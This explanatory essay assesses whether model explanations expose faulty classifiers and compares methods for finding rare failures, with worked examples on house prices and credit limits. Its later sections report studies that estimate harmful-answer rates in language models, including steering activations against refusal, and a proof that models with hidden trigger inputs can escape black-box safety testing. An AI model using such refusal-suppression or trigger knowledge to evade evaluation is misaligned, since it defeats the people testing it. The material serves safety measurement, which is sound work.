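Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one group about possible spurious signals and gave the other no warning. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and others saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network's output depends on a user-chosen concept, such as "tag". The table gives the median ratings.

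| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning, because none led participants to reject the faulty networks. This standard is strict, since all three methods lowered the median rating for faulty networks from 4 to 3, and the median for sound networks stayed at 4 with SmoothGrad and TCAV. But a rating of 3 means that participants were undecided about a model that should not be used. Participants clearly rejected the faulty networks only when they had a warning and used TCAV, which requires access to the network's internals and someone who thinks of testing for a tag. The study did not include LIME or SHAP.

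Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations often contain the information needed to identify a faulty model, but in a form people cannot see. They replaced the human user with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the network is faulty. For each of three artifacts, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on images of simple shapes. They then trained the second classifier on 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30.

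With heatmaps, accuracy was 80% for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise across the whole image. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was between 59% and 69% for images that contained no artifact and belonged to a class unconnected with it. These are the images whose explanations an unsuspecting user would most likely look at.

The result shows that an explanation can contain information about a fault even when people fail to spot it. But the second classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks with the same artifact. A company looking for an unknown fault could not do this, because it would need to know the fault to train 70 models that have it.

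Explanations that trace a prediction to the training data may help where a heatmap of the current input cannot. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a small patch that the researchers had added to the training images. It then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heatmap of such a sheep cannot show the cause, because the patch is not in the image. The paper's method highlights the patch in the training images that influenced the prediction, so it needs the training data and not just black-box access.

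*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a large experiment in which attribution methods helped participants detect a model's biases and learn its strategies, but none of the methods helped them understand its failures. One suggested reason is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model relies on, but not what it has recognised there.

### Large mistakes by a visible model

All these studies used imperfect explanations, and better ones might help more. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) effectively tested the perfect explanation by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some participants saw the formula with its coefficients, while others saw only the prediction. The model used either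 two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve others. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. Yet seeing a formula made people worse at noticing large errors, even though its infidelity was zero. Participants who saw one were less likely to correct the two inflated prices than those who saw a black box.

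Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the unusual apartments. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also read a note that pointed out the strange combination of rooms, and among them the disadvantage of seeing the formula practically disappeared.

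A simple check for unusual inputs can trigger this kind of note without any explanation of the model. For rare and extreme cases, the note may be a better use of a reader's attention than a list of coefficients. However, the participants were laypeople, and an expert might use the formula better. The results also don't directly test LIME or SHAP, which present different information.

The experiments also show that understanding a model and noticing its mistakes are separate skills. Even so, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) measures the benefit of correct explanations by how well people can predict a model's output. It describes the existing evidence on whether explanations help users as mixed, and notes that user studies are still less common than automatic tests.

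### Explaining errors that somebody has already found

Explanations may be more useful after an error has been found. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a language model to detect toxic comments on news sites and tested it on 4,000 comments. It was 94% accurate but missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones. Dhara and Sheth found these errors by comparing the predictions with human labels, then used SHAP and integrated gradients to look for causes in selected cases.

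SHAP traced some false alarms to single words, such as swear words or political jargon, in comments that were harmless in context. A developer could use this to decide what kind of training examples to add. But SHAP also attributed correct verdicts to a few strong words, so a moderator without the labels could not tell from this pattern which verdicts were wrong. Dhara and Sheth studied individual cases. To show that a pattern flags errors, they would have to count how often it also appears among the 3,762 correct predictions.

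People can also look for patterns in labelled errors without explaining any predictions. Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, learned simple rules that describe the inputs on which a model fails. For a model that answers questions about images, one rule covers questions that begin with "what" and mention a letter. The model got 82.7% of these wrong because it could not read text in images. The rules covered 14.1% of this model's errors and 60.8% of the errors of a second model, which answers common-sense questions. Unlike Dhara and Sheth's case studies, such rules can flag new predictions as suspicious. But Gao and colleagues kept only rules that were at least 60% accurate on held-out data, and a failure that has happened only once cannot produce such a rule.

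Tax audits offer a rare chance to compare explanations with known facts. Researchers working with the US Internal Revenue Service used line-by-line audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which showed how much each person had misreported on each line. They tested whether local explanations of a model's predicted total could recover these amounts. Better models had better explanations, but even with a theoretically perfect model of the total, the explanations did not capture the true risk of each line. Estimating that risk directly may be more accurate.

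An explanation describes which inputs raise the model's prediction, and these can differ from the places where something is wrong. Suppose people who claim large travel expenses also tend to hide rental income. A perfect model would then use the travel claim to predict a high total, and SHAP could correctly attribute much of the prediction to it. An auditor who followed the attribution would examine the travel receipts, while the missing money was on another line.

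### The case for explanations in medicine

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that critics expect too much, because an explanation can be useful to a doctor even if it does not reproduce the model's actual reasoning. People also rely on experts whose stated reasons differ from the process that led to their judgement. Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations may not reliably detect spurious correlations, but say they can still help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

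People who argue that explanations help find model errors rely mainly on a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists using a black-box AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw heatmaps explaining its predictions. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

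This is good evidence that explanations can help people flag errors. The radiologist can see the X-ray and has the medical knowledge to judge it, and a heatmap may direct attention to the right place. It is no evidence that explanations help people find errors on other X-rays or rule them out, because nobody searched for such errors or tried to show that the system is safe across a range of X-rays.

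Even for flagging, an average gain is weak evidence about rare errors. An improvement of 4.7 percentage points means 470 more correct decisions in 10,000 cases. If the system makes a catastrophic error in one of those 10,000 cases, catching it would add 0.01 points. The study's result would be almost the same if the heatmap led the radiologist to accept that error.

This possibility is realistic, because Hatherley and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations made people more likely to defer to a machine or made the team perform worse. Other studies found that explanations reduced overreliance. As one remedy, Hatherley and colleagues suggest having doctors make their own judgement before seeing the AI's, which fits the third experiment with New York apartments. They also recommend combining several explanations to limit the harm from a single misleading one. This could backfire for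 a rare failure, because averaging also weakens the signal when only one explanation reveals it.

### The missing test with a rare failure

None of these experiments involved a planted failure that was both rare and very large. The wolf classifier was wrong about two of the ten photographs, the unusual apartments were two of twelve, and adding the artifacts changed most of the faulty networks' predictions. The faults were also accidental or planted for a test, whereas a developer can deliberately build a model that misleads explainers.

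These experiments also did not compare explanations with random testing at the same number of queries. Such a comparison might favor random testing when failures are rare. With default settings, ten LIME explanations use 50,000 queries. If a failure affects one real house in 10,000, the ten explained houses include an affected one only 0.1% of the time, while a random sample of 50,000 real houses includes at least one 99.3% of the time. If the model values that house at a billion euros, the user can find it by sorting the outputs by size. LIME's altered rows might also trigger the failure, but the user sees only the coefficients.

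Random testing loses much of this advantage if the wrong outputs look ordinary. Someone would then have to establish the true prices of thousands of houses, which takes far more work than reading ten explanations. A fair experiment would therefore also have to limit the number of true values and the hours of human attention available to each method. Explanations could do better in such an experiment if the fault also affects ordinary predictions, as the snow did. If it affects only the failing houses, explanations of the predictions for ten ordinary houses would not reveal it.

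## Other ways to find or limit rare failures

A random test uses nearly all its queries on inputs where the model works. Engineers who estimate how often a structure will collapse have the same problem, so they use methods that sample more heavily where failures are likely and then correct the estimate for that bias. These methods find failures and estimate how common they are. Ruling out failures requires a proof or a limit built into the system, and flagging them as they arise requires a check on each new input.

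### Finding failures with importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution Q, in which failures are more common than in the original distribution P. Each draw gets a weight that undoes the change:

estimate of p = (1/n) · Σ [ P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ) ] · h(xᵢ)

Here h(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average for any Q that can produce every failing input, because multiplying by P/Q turns an average over Q back into an average over P.

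The house-price model from earlier fails when three features all fall in narrow ranges, each with a probability of 2%, so p is 8 in a million.

1. Draw each of the three features from its narrow range half of the time instead of 2% of the time.
2. A draw now lands in all three ranges with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%.
3. Each such draw gets the weight (0.02/0.5)³ = 0.000064.
4. On average, the estimate is 0.125 × 0.000064 = 0.000008, which is correct.

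With 700 queries, the standard error is 10% of p. Plain sampling needs 12.5 million queries for the same precision.

Choosing a good Q requires already knowing the three ranges. If Q favours the wrong range for each feature, a draw from it is about 7.5 times less likely to hit the failure than a draw from plain sampling, and 700 queries will almost certainly give an estimate of zero.

### Finding failures with subset simulation

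Subset simulation doesn't require knowing where the failures are, but it needs a score that rises on the way to them. It splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

p = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F_m | F_(m−1))

Each event F is a stricter version of the one before, and the last is the failure itself. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often a language model produces an extremely long answer, which wastes computing power. They needed only query access. A fixed procedure turned lists of random numbers into prompts, and the score was the length of the answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. One run on the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.6 went as follows:

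1. Draw 1,000 prompts and query the model on each. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 492 tokens.
2. Keep those 100 prompts and generate 900 more by randomly changing the numbers behind them. Reject any change that takes the answer back below 492 tokens.
3. Find the longest tenth again and repeat. The next two thresholds were 1,022 and 2,243 tokens.
4. Count the answers in the last set that reach the target of 6,000 tokens. The share was about 23%.

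The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 2.3 in 10,000, from 3,700 queries. The same number of plain queries would have produced, on average, less than one answer that long. If the prompts within each set were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need about 140,000 queries to match that precision. The actual reduction in queries is smaller because many prompts descend from the same few.

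Eshra and colleagues also found that using a different model to construct the prompts changed the estimates for the same target model and behaviour by up to a factor of 100, so they warn against reading the figures as failure rates in actual use. They compared their method with plain sampling only for more common events, so its accuracy for much rarer ones is unconfirmed.

Subset simulation would probably miss the million-euro spike in the house-price model. If the score is the predicted price, the search moves towards the largest and newest houses, and nothing about a 40-year-old house of 149 m² indicates that a spike is close. The search would quickly reach the absurdly high limits in the credit model, because the output rises steadily with income.

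The score must also be computable for every query. Counting tokens requires only the output, but calculating the error of a price estimate requires the true price. Invented houses have no true price, so a search over thousands of them has to use a substitute, such as the size of the output or the disagreement with a second model.

### Estimates for language models in 2026

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model can fail on a prompt it has handled safely many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing tokens partly at random, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

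To estimate such probabilities with fewer answers, they used importance sampling. They shifted the model's internal activations in a direction that makes refusals less likely, sampled answers from this altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

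The method requires the model's weights and a second model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the second model makes mistakes. Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording of a request. Rewording one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is too small to check by plain sampling.

This importance sampler did less well in a later comparison. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested it against their own method, which pauses the model while it writes a batch of answers, copies unfinished answers of kinds that are rare in the batch, and drops some of the common ones. The method adjusts the answers' weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. The table shows estimated probabilities of a harmful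 answer from Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 answers per run, next to a reference estimate from 10,000 plain samples.

| Type of request | Reference | Importance sampler | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Liu and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, and none of these events is very rare. They also studied a rarer one, a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. The best version of their method matched plain sampling with 2.16 times as many samples, while a version that grouped the unfinished answers at random matched plain sampling with only 0.18 times as many. By the same calculation, the figure for the importance sampler on this prompt was about 0.6. Even for the best version of their method, the standard deviation between runs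 was larger than the probability being estimated, so a single run gives little information about it.

For still rarer events, the available tests use tiny models. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often a random input makes a model with one, two or four layers choose a particular token. The probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, and the reference values came from about 4.3 billion samples. Importance sampling over input texts often returned zero because it found no input that triggered the token. A method that recombines parts of the model's activations overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their own method, a form of subset simulation on the activations, was closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. Which method scored best depended on how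 heavily the scoring penalised underestimates, which are usually worse than overestimates for catastrophic failures.

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to choose which prompts to test more. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts five times each on the model Qwen 2.5 7B. Of the prompts without a failure, 16.0% failed at least once in a separate run of 150 answers each, although the overall share of unsafe answers was nearly the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%). The tenth of these prompts that a simple predictor ranked as riskiest contained 2.54 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth. Ranking them by similarity to prompts that had already failed worked almost as well, at 2.40 times. Some of the hidden failures may be false alarms, because a prompt counts as one after a single reported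 failure in 150 answers, and in a check of 200 answers a human confirmed only 81% of the failures the automatic judge reported. The ranking also provides little information about failures that resemble no earlier one.

### Lower bounds for black-box tests

All these savings depend on some clue to where the failures are. In a preprint, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates what a tester can achieve without one. Two models give identical outputs except on certain trigger inputs, where one of them fails. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test inputs but at least a share δ of the inputs in actual use. The tester runs m random tests and estimates the average loss in use. Whatever the method, its expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

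(δ · L / 4) · (1 − ε)^m

The last factor is the chance that all m tests miss the triggers. The tester then sees the same outputs from both models and must give both the same estimate, although their true average losses differ by at least δ · L.

L is the difference between the average loss on trigger inputs and the average loss on all others. Srivastava measures losses on a scale from 0 to 1, so L cannot exceed 1. The proof does not depend on this limit, so the formula also holds for losses in euros. Suppose the three narrow ranges describe the housing estate that accounts for 2% of sales but only 8 in a million of LIME's draws. Then δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.000008, and with 5,000 draws the bound is 0.0048 · L.

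| Loss gap L | Minimum expected error in the estimated average loss |
|---|---|
| 100,000 euros | 480 euros |
| 1 million euros | 4,800 euros |
| 1 billion euros | 4.8 million euros |

More tests shrink the last factor but never make it zero. After a million draws, a loss gap of a billion euros still leaves an expected error of about 1,700 euros, and a gap a thousand times larger leaves 1.7 million. If L is unbounded, so is the error for any fixed number of tests. A tester who promises to be within 1,000 euros of the true average therefore needs a limit on L from another source, as with Bahadur and Savage's theorem.

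Choosing each test in response to earlier outputs does not help in the worst case. Srivastava scatters the triggers so irregularly that any new query hits one with probability ε. The minimum error is then (ε · L / 4) · (1 − mε), again proportional to L. Real failure regions are probably less scattered, so methods like subset simulation may still find them.

For random tests, Srivastava also shows that ln(1/η)/ε queries detect a trigger with probability 1 − η, which for η = 5% is the familiar 3/p rule. The theorem states that this many queries are necessary, but the proof only shows that they are sufficient. The difference is negligible. For ε = 0.001 and η = 5%, the formula gives 2,996 queries, when 2,995 are enough.

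Testing on past cases has another gap, because a bank learns whether a loan was repaid only if it granted the loan. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) studies the average loss in the worst cases when past decisions hide some outcomes. Suppose a bank knows the outcomes for a quarter of its applicants, and half of those applicants defaulted. One model always predicts repayment and another always predicts default. Each is wrong in half of the known cases, but either could be far better than the other, depending on the hidden outcomes. Even unlimited data of the same kind would not show which model is better.

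Mansouri proposes assuming a limit on how much hidden outcomes differ from known ones and uncovering the most informative hidden outcomes first. In an experiment with loan data, uncovering 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the remaining uncertainty about large losses, compared with 16% when the outcomes were chosen at random. The guarantees also require losses between 0 and 1.

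### Excluding failures by proof

Formal verification, like the solver that Ignatiev and colleagues applied to boosted trees, uses a model's structure to prove a statement for every input in a region. Suppose a small ReLU network prices houses by area alone, in thousands of euros:

f(area) = 310 + 3 · ReLU(area − 90) − 2 · ReLU(area − 130)

To find limits on its output for all areas from 100 to 140 m², a verifier can pass the whole interval through the network:

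1. The first unit receives values from 10 to 50 and passes them on unchanged.
2. The second unit receives values from −30 to 10, so its output lies between 0 and 10.
3. The lowest possible combination is 310 + 30 − 20 = 320, and the highest is 310 + 150 − 0 = 460.

This covers infinitely many inputs without sampling any of them. The limits are correct but loose, since the true range is 340 to 440. The upper limit is too high because it combines the first unit's output at 140 m² with a second-unit output that occurs only up to 130 m². Splitting the region at 130 m² raises the lower limit to 340, and further splits bring the upper limit closer to 440. An exact calculation can treat each unit as either on or off, but a network with n units may then require up to 2ⁿ cases. For large networks, verifiers can often produce only loose limits or cover only small regions.

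A verifier with access to the house-price model could prove that a region contains no million-euro spike, or return an input inside the spike if there is one. It cannot prove that 440 is the right price. But if experts know that houses of this size sell for between 250 and 600, and the model's output is proved to stay between 320 and 460, its error cannot exceed 280. If the area has no upper limit, this network's output keeps rising by 1,000 euros per square metre, so it has no maximum.

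### Limits set by design

A developer can also impose a maximum instead of proving one. Clipping replaces any output below a with a and any output above b with b:

f_clip(x) = min( max( f(x), a ), b )

The output then stays between a and b for every input, however the model behaves. If the true value always lies between c and d, the error is limited too:

| f_clip(x) − y | ≤ max( b − c, d − a )

If the true value has no upper limit, neither does the error, because a true value of b + M makes the error at least M.

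Suppose the bank clips credit limits at 50,000 euros. The applicant whose income the clerk mistyped as 8 million gets 50,000 instead of 2,398,000, and the error falls from 2,376,000 to 28,000. For an applicant who really earns 8 million and should get 2,398,000, clipping turns a correct prediction into one that is 2,348,000 euros too low. Clipping never increases the error when the true value lies between the bounds a and b, but it can when the true value lies outside them. Clipping also makes an absurd output look ordinary, so the bank should record the original output and have someone check every case where clipping changed it.

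Another option is to use a monotone model. A model is monotone in a feature if raising that feature never lowers the output, or never raises it. The linear house model's output always rises with area and falls with age. For houses of 90 to 130 m² that are up to 50 years old, the output is therefore lowest for the smallest, oldest house (285) and highest for the largest, newest one (430). If the developer has guaranteed monotonicity, these two queries are enough to bound the output for the whole region. The guarantee also rules out the spike, because with the spike a house just above 151 m² would be priced a million euros lower than a slightly smaller one. It does not limit how high the output can go as houses get ever larger.

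For some interpretable models, a person can find the largest output without a search. A decision tree with three levels of splits, for example, has at most eight different outputs, and a person can read off the largest. Whether that output is ever far wrong still depends on the true values.

A system can also refuse to predict when an input is outside a permitted range and pass the case to a person. A bank that refuses incomes above 500,000 euros would send both the mistyped income and the genuine one to a loan officer, who can phone the applicant. Refusal also helps clipping, because the true value may have known limits within the permitted range. If the right credit limit for incomes up to 500,000 always lies between 0 and 150,000, clipping predictions to the same interval rules out errors above 150,000. However, a person must handle every refused case. Refusal also wouldn't prevent the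 error at the spike, because 150 m² and 40 years are both ordinary values.

### Flagging inputs far from the training data

The simplest check compares each feature with its range in the training data, which catches an income of 8 million but not an unusual combination of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account. For two features measured in standard deviations from their averages, u and v, with correlation r, it is

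D² = ( u² − 2r · u · v + v² ) / ( 1 − r² )

If area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.9, a house two standard deviations above average in both has D ≈ 2.1. A house two standard deviations above average in area but two below in number of rooms has D ≈ 8.9. Both houses could pass a check on each feature separately, even though the second has a very unusual combination of area and rooms.

With many features, D² can miss one unusual value. For 200 independent, normally distributed features, D² averages 200 with a standard deviation of 20. A value five standard deviations from its average adds about 25, which is barely noticeable, so the separate range checks are still worth running. Another common check, the distance to the nearest training rows, works better when the data form several clusters, but it depends on how the features are scaled.

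Checks that compare a new input with the training data don't use the input's true value, so they measure unfamiliarity rather than error. They flag errors only to the extent that the model is worse on unfamiliar inputs. They can flag a correct prediction, because a linear model can be exactly right far outside its training range. They can also miss an error on familiar inputs, such as those from a housing estate that supplied 2% of the training rows.

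### What an explanation adds to a known failure

Once one of these methods has found a failing input, a local explanation can help trace the cause. Suppose a search finds a house in the three-feature failure region, where the model's output is a billion euros too high. SHAP splits the excess equally among the features jointly necessary for it. Unless a background row also lies in the failure region, each of the three features gets about 333 million euros and the other seven get none of the excess.

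With its default settings, LIME would probably not help, because the failing row would raise all ten coefficients by similar amounts, as the mistyped income raised both coefficients in the credit model. Anchors would also work poorly if each of its conditions covered a quarter of the data. Each narrow range fills only 8% of that quarter, so even with all three correct conditions, only about 0.05% of the inputs that met the rule would be failures.

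Starting from the house with the absurd price, an engineer can change the three features SHAP identified, one at a time, until the absurd price disappears. If the failure region is a box, repeatedly halving the interval locates each of its six boundaries in about ten queries, or about 60 in total. The bank can then count how many past customers fall inside the box to see how common the failure is in practice.

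Importance sampling also needs these ranges. After retraining the model, the engineer can draw each of the three features from its range half of the time, independently of the others. If the failure is still there, 23 such draws have a 95% chance of hitting it, while LIME's default sampling would need about 374,000 draws for the same chance.
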